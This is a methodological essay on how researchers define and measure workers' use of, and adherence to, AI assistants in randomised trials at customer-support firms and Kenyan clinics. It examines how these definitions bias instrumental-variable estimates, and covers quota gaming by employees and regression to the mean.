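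People doing the same job in the same office therefore got the assistant at different times, which makes the comparison informative. But access was not assigned at random. Before they had access, agents who would later receive the assistant resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never received it. The main estimate therefore compares each agent with her own past and adjusts for the calendar month and her experience. This gives the 15% gain mentioned earlier, or 0.30 more resolved problems an hour. Because managers might have picked agents who were about to improve, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the date on which an agent's team first got access as an instrument for her own date. That estimate was larger, at 0.55 more resolved problems an hour.

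The company ran a randomised pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. The researchers could not find out who had been in the control group, so they compared the 22 treated agents they could identify with everyone who did not yet have the assistant. The results resemble the main ones, but this comparison was not randomised.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured adherence using the developer's rule, which counted an agent as following a suggestion if she copied it or typed something highly similar. Average adherence was 38%, and the middle half of the monthly rates lay between 23% and 50%. They note that adherence was close to published figures for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose users accept 27–46% of its suggestions.

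Any rule of this kind needs a threshold for "highly similar". A common method uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The result, the cosine similarity, is 1 for texts with the same meaning and 0 for unrelated ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it for another purpose, to track how agents' language changed, and report that "Can you help me with logging in?" and "Why is my login not working?" score 0.68. These would count as the same message with a threshold of 0.65 but not with one of 0.7. A low threshold includes replies that only share a topic with the suggestion, and a high one excludes some paraphrases.

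Coincidental matches are probably most common among the best agents, because the assistant learned from their writing. Researchers could estimate how often they occur by running the assistant for agents without access, hiding its suggestions, and applying the same matching rule.

#### Why the gains by adherence do not show the effect of adhering more

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted agents into five groups by the share of suggestions they followed in their first month with the assistant. Productivity rose by 10% in the group that followed the fewest and by close to 25% in the group that followed the most, with a steady increase in between.

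Getting the first group to follow as many suggestions as the last would not necessarily raise its gain from 10% to 25%. The same pattern would appear if new agents gained 25% from the assistant and experienced agents gained 10%, however many suggestions they followed, and new agents happened to follow more. In that case, pressing experienced agents to follow more suggestions would achieve nothing. The example is extreme, but in the study, agents with less than three months' experience at first followed 37% of suggestions, compared with 30% for those with more than a year, and access helped new agents far more.

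Comparing each agent with her own past removes lasting differences in skill, but not differences in how much agents stand to gain. Those who follow many suggestions may do so because the suggestions are unusually useful to them, in which case their 25% gain overstates what others would get from following as many. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

"Generative AI at Work" argues that the suggestions were not simply useless to agents with low adherence, since those agents should then have gone on ignoring them, but their adherence rose over the following months. This is some evidence that agents came to value the advice. However, the most skilled agents increased their adherence as fast as anyone, even though access slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Following a suggestion is less work than composing a reply, and agents may do more of it for that reason alone.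 Measuring the effect of greater adherence would require an experiment that encourages randomly chosen agents, all with access, to follow more of the suggestions.

#### What outages reveal about learning

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used occasional outages of the assistant to observe agents who were used to its help but temporarily had none. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system with a load test, and almost 100% of chats had no suggestions. During outages, agents who had had the assistant for only a month handled chats little faster than before they got it, but after three months they were clearly faster.

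During an outage, a log would record no AI use, although earlier use was still shortening chats. An analysis that attributed each chat's result to AI use in that chat would therefore attribute the improvement to working without AI. The estimates are noisy, and outages may have coincided with unusual chats. The third of agents who had followed the most suggestions in their first month became faster during outages, while the third who had followed the fewest did not. Reading suggestions without acting on them may therefore teach agents little, though agents chose how many suggestions to follow, and the groups could also differ in how quickly they learn.

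### Reading adherence from the finished record

At Penda, the AI Consult software automatically sends the patient's record to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions. If the model finds no problem, a green tick appears. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore, but she must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing. She can then change the record or leave it alone. If she changes it, the model checks it again.

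Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the AI from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, covers nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. Independent physicians read a sample of the records from the main period, which began in March, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with access.

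Penda measured adherence by the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check of at least one section was still red. It could also calculate this rate for clinicians without access because it ran the tool for them in "shadow mode", logging its responses without displaying them. In the first weeks, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so the alerts were having almost no effect. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told clinicians how their left-in-red rates ranked among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% among those without it.

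The 20-point gap is larger than the share of visits in which clinicians corrected something because of an alert. Korom and colleagues also report how many visits started in red, meaning that the first check of some section was red. This share fell from 45% to 35% during the study among clinicians with access and stayed at 45–50% among those without it, so by the end clinicians with access started 10–15 points lower. Between the first check and the last, their share of red visits fell 15 points, from 35% to 20%, while the share for clinicians who never saw an alert fell 5–10 points, from 45–50% to 40%. On this rough arithmetic, half to three-quarters of the 20-point gap already existed at the first check, and responses to alerts account for the rest.

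Korom and colleagues interpret the falling number of red starts as learning. The decline appears even in the checks of the patient's history alone, although an alert about the history may also improve the diagnosis that the clinician writes a few minutes later. A rate of adherence per alert would not capture the benefit of learning, because a clinician who has learned to avoid a mistake no longer gets an alert to follow. The rate could even fall if clinicians learn to avoid the mistakes they used to correct most readily.

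The record can also differ from the care the patient received. Some clinicians were used to writing up a visit after sending the patient to collect medicines, by which time it was too late to correct the prescription on the screen. Once Penda began ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rates, they also had a reason to write notes that the software would accept. Their notes grew to about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians graded the records and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be explained by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it, because a language model was grading notes that clinicians had revised in response to a language model.

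Still, the final colour of the treatment section was related to the quality of treatment. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where that section ended in red, 54% where it ended in yellow and 34% where it ended in green. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so the left-in-red rate for that section measures little besides agreement with the model.

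Experts can also read the alert and the record and judge what the clinician did. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, did this in a separate randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda between April and July 2025, this time without incentives to use it. Reviewers judged 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The last figure is not directly comparable with the earlier study's 20% left in red, because it is a share of red alerts, while the 20% is a share of all visits, including those that never had a red alert.

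Partial adherence, the largest category here, is hard to detect from a colour that either changes or doesn't. Expert review is expensive, and Agweyu and colleagues applied it only to the group with access. The trial also gives reason not to treat adherence as a substitute for results. Access improved the notes, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with access and 2.0% in the group without, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

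A third way to use the finished work is to compare it with a version saved before the advice arrives. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a care plan for each patient, receive feedback from a language model and then revise the plan if they wished. Physicians who saw the same patients assessed both versions without knowing which was which. The draft shows what the worker planned for that patient, so researchers don't have to estimate how many problems she would have corrected anyway. It is a fair benchmark only if she writes it as carefully as she would if she expected no feedback. If earlier feedback has already improved her drafts, the comparison understates the tool's effect.

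### When workers have a reason to inflate the count

All of the records described so far become less reliable if the employer rewards or punishes what they measure. *When Less Is More* shows how much less reliable they became at a Chinese company with about 5,000 office, sales and research staff. The company introduced an assistant built on DeepSeek's language models on 1 March 2025, and only 14.8% of staff had tried it by the end of the month. It then imposed the monthly quota of 200 queries, with a warning for the first failure to meet it and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures.

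By the end of June, 59.1% had sent at least one query. But in 12% of the months in which an employee used the assistant, she sent exactly 200 queries, and in 95% she sent no more than 220. People who ask for help when their work calls for it would not stop at the same round number. The timing also suggests that the needs of the work were not all that drove use. Each working day early in the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few days for 7–8%.

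The researchers also analyzed the text of the queries. They counted a query as repeated if it duplicated one the employee had already sent that month, and used a language model to classify the rest as related to work or not. The classifier agreed well with human judges on a sample of 1,000. Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were repeated, personal or off-task. The true share of pointless queries could be higher, since a repeated query with one word changed was not counted as repeated, and employees may have asked plausible questions about work without wanting the answers.

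In July 2025 head office cut the target to 100, after complaints that 200 took too much time. It announced the change in a memo that some branches read as an order and others as a suggestion. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched at once, 8 switched later in the year and 15 went on enforcing 200. In branches that had switched, the spike in the data moved to the new target, with 11% of active employees sending exactly 100 queries, and the share of repeated or off-task queries fell to 18%.

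Comparing branches over time, the researchers estimate that the lower target cut monthly queries by 28.7 per employee, of which 26.0 were repeated or off-task. The fall in other queries, 2.7, could be due to chance. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%. Nobody randomised the switch, so the estimates depend on the branches being comparable. Usage and sales had followed similar trends beforehand, and the branches that switched did not differ significantly from the others. The sales figure comes from only eight branches, so it warrants more caution than the query figures.

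#### What a false count does to the LATE

Take again the firm in which 40% of the treatment group use the tool and gain 10 units each, so that the ITT effect is 4. Now the firm demands a minimum number of queries from everyone with access, and another 30% of the group send pointless ones to avoid a fine. The log shows 70% as users. If the pointless queries cost no time, the ITT effect is still 4 and the estimated effect of use is 4 / 0.7 = 5.7 instead of 10. In general,

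estimated LATE = true LATE × (real first stage / recorded first stage),

as long as the false entries have no effect of their own. Inflated use therefore makes the tool look weaker, the reverse of what happens when the log misses users.

But pointless queries take time. If each of the 30% loses 2 units of output, the ITT effect falls to 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 and the ratio to 4.9. Removing these workers from the count of users raises the ratio only to 3.4 / 0.4 = 8.5, not to 4 / 0.4 = 10, because the wasted time violates the exclusion restriction.

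Coincidental matches under a text-similarity rule can bias the estimated effect up or down. Suppose the rule wrongly counts a tenth of non-users as users. If researchers apply it only to the treatment group, recorded use is 46% and the estimated LATE is 8.7. If they also apply it to hidden suggestions in the control group, recorded use there is 10%, the first stage is 36% and the estimated LATE is 11.1. The second approach lets researchers correct for the false matches, because if they know that nobody in the control group saw a suggestion, they can work out the error rate from that 10%.

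The medical-device company experiment shows how misleading a count of queries can be. Suppose an analyst treated the lower target as an instrument for AI use and divided the 7% rise in sales by the fall of 28.7 queries. Each query would then appear to reduce sales by about 0.24%. The first stage would be strong, with an F-statistic of about 24, but this would show only that assignment changed the recorded count, which does not always mean that it changed use. The estimate would mostly reflect the effect of sending queries that nobody needed. Counting only the non-repeated, work-related queries would raise the apparent reduction in sales to 2.6% per query, with an F-statistic of about 0.3. The paper rightly avoids both calculations and presents the 7% as the effect of changing the target.

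### Tools that run unasked and models that change

The first version of AI Consult, in 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button, which happened in about 60% of visits. The 2025 version checked every visit in the background, so use by the old measure rose to 100% without any decision by clinicians. Counting calls to the model would be no better, because each revision of a record triggers another call. A high count can mean that the clinician heeded an alert or that the visit was long and difficult.

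Use is harder to record when the AI is an agent, meaning a system that carries out a task of many steps on its own. One instruction from a worker can set off hundreds of actions, so counting instructions understates the AI's contribution and counting actions overstates the worker's involvement. If the agent starts on a schedule or in response to an incoming message, there may be no instruction to count. Researchers can still record whether the worker kept, changed or discarded the result, so the finished work is the most promising place to measure adherence. To do this, they need a copy of the agent's output from before anyone edited it, and a record of which changes a person made and which the agent made. Working time is even harder to record when someone supervises several agents at once.

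The tool may also change during a trial. During the first month at Penda, the team rewrote AI Consult's instructions, adjusted the threshold for an alert and made the software faster. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 4% in that month and 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the coaching and feedback that began in March, but by then the clinicians also had a better tool and more practice with it, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

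Changing the threshold also changes the measure of adherence, because the model that gives the advice also produces the red ratings. If Penda had looked only at clinicians with access, a more lenient threshold would have looked like better adherence. Shadow mode protects against this because any threshold change affects both groups on the same day. Text-similarity rules have a related weakness, since an update that makes suggestions longer will reduce the number of replies that match them closely, even if agents take as much from them as before.

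When a tool improves during a trial, the LATE also gives the better version extra weight. Suppose 20% of the treatment group use a version that adds 5 units in the first half of a trial, and 60% use a version that adds 15 in the second half. The ITT effect over the whole trial is (0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 15) / 2 = 5 and the average first stage is 0.4, so the LATE is 12.5. The plain average of the two versions' effects is 10. The LATE is correct for the use that took place, but it differs from the effect of either version, including the second, which is the only one the firm can buy.

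In the customer-support study, the developer sent updates to all agents who already had access. To check for a change in quality, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared early and late cohorts in their first month with the assistant, when each was still using the version it had started with. The cohorts gained about equally, which suggests that the updates made little difference, at least to beginners.

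It helps if researchers log the model version with every suggestion and report it exactly. Agweyu and colleagues name the model and its settings and describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time. But they give the version as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and the trial enrolled its first patients on 22 April. Either those patients' clinicians had an earlier version or the date is a mistake.

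## How much does the definition of adherence change the result?

In the Alibaba trial, the assistant's estimated effect on one measure of speed ranges from about 10% to about 35%, depending on how researchers define use. Every estimate uses the same agents, chats and random assignment. The trial is well suited to this comparison because its log separates suggestions that agents sent unchanged from those they edited first, and because control agents could not use the assistant.

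### The trial and its codes

All 5,940 agents had been in the job for less than a year, most for four or five months. Both groups had a panel with the customer's history and a searchable library of standard replies, so control agents didn't have to write every answer from scratch. The assistant made its suggestions at the start of a chat. For the rest of the chat, which lasted almost eight minutes on average, treated agents had the same tools as control agents.

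Ni and colleagues have data on 2.56 million chats from the trial and the four weeks before it, when nobody had the assistant. They measure speed by the length of the chat and by *issue identification time*, which runs from the start of the chat until the agent has confirmed what the problem is and averages 35.5 seconds. They measure quality by customers' ratings from 1 to 5, available for about 15% of chats, and by whether the customer came back with the same problem within three days, as 38% did.

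The log records whether an agent sent a suggestion unchanged (complete adherence) or edited it first (partial adherence), but not how much she changed. Removing a greeting and rewriting most of the diagnosis both count as partial.

The rates given earlier (0.219 complete, 0.070 partial, 0.287 for any use) are averages over agent-days. Ni and colleagues calculated a share for each agent on each working day, then averaged the shares. An agent who used the assistant in both her chats on a quiet day therefore counts as much as one who used it in all 40 chats on a busy day. If every chat counts equally instead, the rates fall to 0.171, 0.044 and 0.215, which means that use was less common on agent-days with many chats.

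In an anonymous survey five months after the trial, 67% of the 834 agents who responded said they tended to follow the assistant at busy times, but during the trial agents had used it slightly less often when they had more chats open.

### From access to use

Ni and colleagues estimate the effect of access by comparing the change in treated agents' daily averages from the month before the trial with the change in control agents' averages over the same days. They estimate the effect of use with assignment as an instrument for the share of chats with any use. Standard errors are in brackets.

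| Outcome | Effect of access (ITT) | Effect of use in every chat (LATE) |
|---|---|---|
| Issue identification time, in logs | −0.082 (0.012) | −0.323 (0.046) |
| Chat duration, in logs | −0.011 (0.005) | −0.042 (0.020) |
| Customer rating, 1 to 5 | +0.042 (0.018) | +0.184 (0.079) |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −0.012 (0.005) | −0.054 (0.021) |
| Share of chats with a repeat contact | 0.000 (0.002) | 0.000 (0.009) |

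Access to the assistant saved about 3 seconds in identifying the problem and 6 seconds over the whole chat. It did not reduce the time agents spent typing. Customers gave slightly better ratings but came back with the same problem just as often, so the assistant seems to have made the service more pleasant without solving more problems.

Dividing the effect of access by the increase in use reproduces the first row. Access raised the share of chats with any use by 0.254 (the first stage) and changed log identification time by −0.082, and −0.082 / 0.254 = −0.323. Because the outcome is a logarithm, this corresponds to multiplying identification time by e^−0.323 = 0.724, a cut of 27.6%. Ni and colleagues describe it as 32.3% because they read the coefficient directly as a percentage, which works well for small effects like the −0.011 for chat duration but not for one this large. For ratings,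 the first stage is 0.228, because the calculation includes only days on which a customer rated the agent, and 0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184.

The first stage of 0.254 is lower than the average use of 0.287, probably because the regression compares agents with their own past. Agents who started too late to have chats in the month before the trial can't contribute to that comparison, and newer agents tended to use the assistant more.

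The choice of time unit also affects the estimates. As a robustness check, Ni and colleagues repeat the analysis with a share for each agent and hour instead of each agent and day, which gives long, busy days more weight. The effects keep the same direction, and the estimated cut in identification time at full use becomes 31%. However, the estimated cut in chat duration rises from 4% to 7%, even though the definition of use is unchanged.

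### Three definitions, one experiment

The next table shows the effect on identification time under two other definitions of adherence. The figures are illustrative because they are calculated from published averages, and a proper estimate would require the original data. The calculation for complete adherence is based on the assumption that the first stage shrinks in proportion to average use, from 0.254 to 0.254 × 0.219 / 0.287 = 0.194.

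| What counts as use | First stage | Effect in logs | Cut in identification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chats with an unchanged suggestion | 0.194 | −0.423 | 34.5% |
| Share of chats with any suggestion, edited or not | 0.254 | −0.323 | 27.6% |
| Agent sent at least one suggestion in four weeks | 0.821 | −0.100 | 9.5% |

The estimated gain in ratings changes in the same way. It is 0.18 points under the published definition, 0.24 if only unchanged suggestions count, and 0.05 if an agent counts as a user after using one suggestion. Statistical significance doesn't help in choosing among these definitions, because dividing by a different first stage changes the estimate and its standard error by almost the same factor. All three effects on identification time are therefore about seven times their standard errors.

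The last row assumes that 17.9% of agents never sent a suggestion. Ni and colleagues describe the figure this way, but a note to their chart of usage rates refers to agent-days, so it could conceivably be the share of working days without use. Their chat counts suggest the first reading is right. A separate analysis of agents who never used the assistant includes about 177,000 chats, roughly 14% of the treatment group's chats over the two months. If only 17.9% of working days had no use, these agents would account for most of those days, and nearly everyone else would have had to send a suggestion almost every day they worked. That is hard to believe, because so many agents used the assistant only occasionally. The uncertainty matters little here, because with 14% never-users instead of 17.9% the cut would be 9.1% instead of 9.5%.

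### Why an edited suggestion is not "no treatment"

The 34.5% estimate relies on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that assignment affects outcomes only through use as measured, which here means sending suggestions unchanged. But access also led agents to send edited suggestions, in about 6% of chats on the same scale as the first stage. An agent who edits a suggestion has read the diagnosis and kept what was useful, and she might otherwise have had to write the message herself. If this saves time, it violates the exclusion restriction, because the saving is part of the ITT effect and dividing by 0.194 attributes all of it to unchanged suggestions.

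In symbols, if τ_c is the average effect of a complete adherence and τ_p that of a partial one, then

−0.082 = 0.194 × τ_c + 0.060 × τ_p.

This equation has two unknowns, so the estimated effect of unchanged suggestions (τ_c) depends on the effect assumed for edited ones (τ_p). If edited suggestions have no effect, τ_c is −0.423 and the 34.5% is correct. If they help as much as unchanged ones, both effects are −0.323, a cut of 27.6%. If editing made identification about 10% slower (τ_p = +0.1), τ_c would be −0.454, a cut of 36%. Counting an edited suggestion as half a use gives about 31%, which is right only if it has half the effect of an unchanged one.

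The trial data cannot distinguish between these possibilities because Alibaba randomized only access, and the agents decided what to edit. Comparing edited with unedited chats would not help much, since agents presumably edited suggestions that were nearly right and sent unchanged the ones that needed no work. Dropping the edited chats would be worse than miscoding them, because it would remove a particular kind of chat from the treatment group and leave similar chats in the control group. Complete adherence also rose steadily during the trial while partial adherence stayed roughly flat, so the mix of the two changed.

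Andresen and Huber (2021), in *Instrument-based estimation with binarised treatments*, analyse this problem for any treatment that varies in intensity but that researchers record as yes or no. Economists have often used living near a college as an instrument for completing a four-year degree. But living nearby may also lead some people to study for two years and then stop. If those two years raise their wages, the instrument has changed the outcome for people still counted as non-graduates, and the estimated effect of a degree includes their gain. In the Alibaba trial, an edited suggestion is comparable to the two years of college, at least if one ranks it between no use and complete use.

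According to Andresen and Huber, a graded treatment can be reduced to yes or no if everyone whose treatment responds to the instrument also crosses the threshold. "Sent at least one suggestion" meets this condition because control agents sent none, so any treated agent who used the assistant crossed the threshold. The 9.5% estimate is therefore valid in this respect, but it measures something different from the 27.6%. It is the average gain among agents who used the assistant in whatever share of chats they chose, not the gain from using it in all of them.

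One test that Andresen and Huber propose is to calculate the first stage at every possible threshold. It should rise, or at least not fall, up to the chosen threshold and not rise after it. In the Alibaba trial, the first stage is the share of treated agents who reach the threshold, so it is highest at the lowest positive level of use and falls from there. Any threshold above that level would therefore fail the test. If users were defined as agents who sent a suggestion in at least half of their chats, an agent who went from 0 to 40% would count as unaffected even though the assistant had helped her. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) makes the same point about people whose treatment changes without crossing the threshold, and adds that a statistical test may then reject the instrument even though it is valid for the original,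 graded measure.

*Bridging Methodologies* (2024), a review of work by Angrist and Imbens, summarises their 1995 result that yes-or-no coding biases the size of the effect upward but leaves its sign correct. The yes-or-no definition still produced the smallest estimate in the table because the unit of comparison is different. Angrist and Imbens compare the result with the effect of one step of treatment, such as a year of schooling, and crossing a threshold takes at least one step. Here the comparison is with the effect of going from no use to use in every chat, and most agents who crossed the "at least one suggestion" threshold increased their use by only a small part of that amount.

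Changing the definition also changes who belongs to each compliance type, as *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) points out. An agent who edited every suggestion she sent is a complier under the published definition. If only unchanged suggestions count, she becomes a never-taker, and an analysis of never-takers would find that access had affected some of them. Researchers therefore need to use the same definition to test the instrument and to estimate the effect.

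Newer tools may need different codes for adherence. A few months after the trial, according to the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Taobao began testing an AI agent that talked to customers directly while a human monitored it and stepped in when necessary. A worker who did nothing was rejecting the 2024 assistant's suggestion, but doing nothing now lets the AI agent's message stand.

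### Suggestions that agents read but did not send

Even the broadest definition of adherence counts only what agents sent, so the estimate would change if reading suggestions without sending them had even a small effect. Suppose that seeing the suggestion cut identification time by 3%, or about one second, in the roughly 75% of chats where agents did not send it. This would account for 0.022 of the 0.082, and the effect of sending would be (−0.082 + 0.022) / 0.254 = −0.235, a cut of 21% instead of 27.6%.

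Ni and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that access had no effect except through sending. First, the box did not cover the agent's screen or interrupt her work, so the assistant is unlikely to have got in her way, although she could still read its suggestions. Second, they ran a *placebo test*, an analysis of people on whom the treatment should have had no effect. They compared treated agents who never sent a suggestion with the control group, using the same before-and-after method. If access worked only through sending, these agents should show no change.

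| Outcome | Effect of access, all treated agents | "Effect" among agents who never sent a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Issue identification time, in logs | −0.082 (0.012) | +0.010 (0.019) |
| Chat duration, in logs | −0.011 (0.005) | −0.008 (0.008) |
| Customer rating | +0.042 (0.018) | +0.039 (0.030) |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −0.012 (0.005) | −0.011 (0.008) |

None of the placebo estimates is statistically significant, and Ni and colleagues regard this as strong support for the exclusion restriction. That is fair for identification time, at least for these agents, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to +0.05, which excludes any effect close to the one in the full treatment group.

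For ratings, the test is too imprecise to rule out a direct effect. Agents who never sent a suggestion show a gain of 0.039 points, almost as large as the 0.042 found for the treatment group. The interval runs from −0.02 to 0.10, so the gain could easily be chance, but the true effect could also be more than twice the 0.042. As *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025) notes, failing to detect a direct effect does not show that there is none, particularly when the test has little statistical power.

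The method comes from van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, who say that such a test can never verify the exclusion restriction. They also propose subtracting the direct effect found in the placebo group to see what remains. In one of their examples, researchers used being Catholic as an instrument for attending a Catholic high school. The usual estimate was that attendance raised the chance of graduating by 25 percentage points. But being Catholic was also associated with graduation among pupils at public schools, practically none of whom went on to a Catholic high school. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 1 percentage point.

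As a rough illustration, applying the correction to the Alibaba figures reduces the estimated effect of full use on ratings from 0.184 to (0.042 − 0.039) / 0.228 = 0.013 points. The effect on chat duration shrinks from −0.042 to −0.012, but the cut in identification time grows slightly, from 27.6% to about 30%. These corrected figures are even less certain than the originals, and van Kippersluis and Rietveld warn against relying on the point estimates. Still, the calculation shows that the evidence for faster diagnosis is much stronger than the evidence that sending suggestions improved customer ratings.

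The correction assumes that access has the same direct effect on the placebo group as on everyone else. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld consider this most plausible when the group goes untreated "by construction rather than by choice". They give the example of women, who form a natural placebo group for genetic variants that raise the risk of prostate cancer. Alibaba's never-takers, by contrast, had access to the assistant but chose not to send its suggestions. Many may have stopped reading the suggestions. Those agents would show no effect of reading them, even if other agents learned a great deal from doing so. *Direct and Indirect Effects based on Changes-in-Changes* (2019) describes a similar possibility in job training, where an offer may motivate only the people who intend to accept it.

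Comparing treated agents who ignored the assistant with the whole control group is not a randomised comparison. Hirji and Fagerland (2009), in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, call a group defined by what happened after randomisation an "improper subgroup". The treated agents who ignored the assistant selected themselves during the trial, but the control group also includes agents who would have followed it. Comparing each agent with her own past does not solve this if agents who ignored the assistant were already improving faster or slower than the rest.

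The placebo test fits the "at least one suggestion" definition better than it fits the share of chats, the measure Ni and colleagues use. If an agent who sends one suggestion counts as a user for the whole trial, anything she gains from reading suggestions in other chats is part of the effect of being a user. This definition therefore requires only that access has no effect on agents who never sent a suggestion, and those are the agents in the test. If use is measured as the share of chats, reading suggestions must also have no effect in the chats where regular users sent none, and the test doesn't cover those chats.

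### From 29% of chats to all of them

The published tables report the local average treatment effect (LATE) of "100% gen AI usage", but only 6.2% of treated agents used the assistant in every chat. The LATE is the effect of a much smaller change in use, scaled up on the assumption that each further percentage point of use has the same effect.

When use varies by degree, the instrumental-variable estimate is a weighted average of the effects of each step up in use, with each step weighted by the share of people whom assignment moved past it. At Alibaba, access moved about 82% of agents past the first step above zero and 6.2% to the last. The first percentage point of use therefore has about 13 times the weight of the last, and the estimate mostly reflects the effects of low and moderate use.

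The effect of more use depends on how agents chose the chats in which they sent suggestions. If they sent one whenever it saved time, and all the other suggestions were useless, forcing them to send one every time would add nothing. The average cut in identification time would stay at about 8%, the effect of access, instead of rising to 27.6%. Agents seem to have been less discerning than that. In the log, they sent a suggestion in 22.8% of chats where the AI's diagnosis matched the category they later recorded, and in 19.1% of chats where it did not. Some of the unused suggestions must have been good, but full use would also mean sending the wrong diagnoses.

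It would also mean including the 18% of agents who never sent anything. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out that an experiment provides no outcomes under treatment for such people.

The extrapolation is hardest to believe when Ni and colleagues split the agents into fifths by average customer rating in the month before the trial. All figures below are points on the five-point scale.

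| Agents by earlier rating | Mean before the trial | Change among treated agents | Effect of access (ITT) | Effect of full use (LATE) | Mean before plus LATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 | +0.80 | +0.81 | +2.14 | 4.33 |
| Second | 2.88 | +0.26 | +0.19 | +0.64 | 3.52 |
| Middle | 3.27 | +0.14 | +0.08 | +0.32 | 3.59 |
| Fourth | 3.64 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.13 | 3.51 |
| Highest fifth | 4.01 | −0.16 | −0.28 | −1.51 | 2.49 |

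Taken literally, the estimates in the last column imply that full use would make the lowest-rated fifth of agents the best on the platform, well above the 4.01 that the top fifth had achieved without AI, and would make the top fifth the worst. The rating scale allows this, but the order of the five groups did not change during the trial. The lowest fifth used the assistant in 39% of chats and the highest in 18%, so the estimates for full use extrapolate far beyond the usage that the researchers observed.

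Ni and colleagues note that the effects need to be scaled by actual use in practice. For the lowest fifth, this gives 0.393 × 2.144 = 0.84, close to the estimated effect of access of 0.81. For the highest, it gives 0.183 × −1.514 = −0.28, the same as the estimated effect. This agreement is not evidence for the LATE, because the LATE is the effect of access divided by the first stage. Multiplying it by a nearly identical rate of use has to return roughly the original number, even if the estimated effect of full use is badly wrong.

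### Did the assistant close the gap between agents?

The effect of access on ratings, +0.81 in the lowest fifth and −0.28 in the highest, has a separate problem because the study sorts agents by the same outcome it then measures. An agent's average rating in one month depends partly on luck, such as how many angry customers she gets. The lowest fifth therefore contains disproportionately many agents who had an unlucky month, and the highest fifth many who had a lucky one. Their luck will usually be closer to average the following month, so the first group's ratings will tend to rise and the second group's to fall, with or without an assistant, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

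*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that regression to the mean is easy to mistake for a programme's effect when there is no equivalent comparison group. Alibaba had one, because the control group also contained agents who had scored badly the month before. Comparing low-rated treated agents with low-rated control agents over the same weeks corrects for the problem. In a regression, this requires *period-by-quintile terms*, which let each fifth's average change differently between the two months, with or without the assistant.

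The published tables show no such terms, only fixed effects for agents and days, some time-varying controls, and the interaction of treatment with each fifth. Day effects remove changes that all agents share, but a rise among low-rated agents and a fall among high-rated ones would remain, and much of them would be included in the estimated effect of the assistant. The estimates look consistent with this. In the lowest fifth, the effect of access is almost identical to the treated agents' own before-and-after change. In the other fifths, it is 0.05 to 0.12 points lower than that change, as if the regression had subtracted a broadly similar trend from each. Before-and-after ratings by fifth for the control group would settle the question, but Ni and colleagues do not report them.

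A rough calculation suggests that the problem is not negligible. Treated agents received about 38 ratings each in the month before the trial, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8, so an agent's average has a standard error of about 0.3 points. If agents' averages follow a bell curve with the spread in the table, their standard deviation is about 0.65, and chance accounts for around a fifth of their variance. The lowest group, about one point below the overall mean, would then be expected to gain 0.2 points in the next month without any help, and the highest group to lose about 0.16. The true figures may be higher, because agents with few ratings are the most likely to end up in the extreme groups by luck. The lowest-rated newcomers may also have been learning the job faster than their colleagues, which would have the same effect on the estimates.

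If the lowest fifth would have gained 0.2 points without access, the effect of access on its ratings falls from 0.8 to about 0.6, and the effect of full use from 2.1 to about 1.6. Its implied mean at full use drops to 3.8, no longer above that of the top fifth. The weakest agents still gained the most on these numbers, which is plausible because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the largest productivity gains, 34%, among novice and low-skilled agents. The loss in the top fifth is less certain. Its ratings fell by only 0.16 points during the trial, about as much as the calculation attributes to luck alone, although ratings in the treatment group as a whole rose slightly.

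The sorting is less likely to have distorted results for other outcomes, because Ni and colleagues did not use those outcomes to sort the agents. Access shortened chats by about 6% in the lowest fifth and had no clear effect in the highest. Repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points in the highest fifth, which supports the idea that the assistant lowered the quality of the best agents' work. However, the difference from the lowest fifth could be due to chance.

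Researchers in other fields routinely check for regression to the mean. In a trial that introduced medical emergency teams at some hospitals, the benefit appeared to depend on a hospital's earlier performance. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* compares this pattern with the one in the control hospitals, finds that they differ, and concludes that regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation. Alibaba has the data for the same check, and because it assigned agents at random, a table of control agents' ratings before and during the trial, broken down by fifth, would be enough.

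## Who counts as a user when adoption is slow or occasional?

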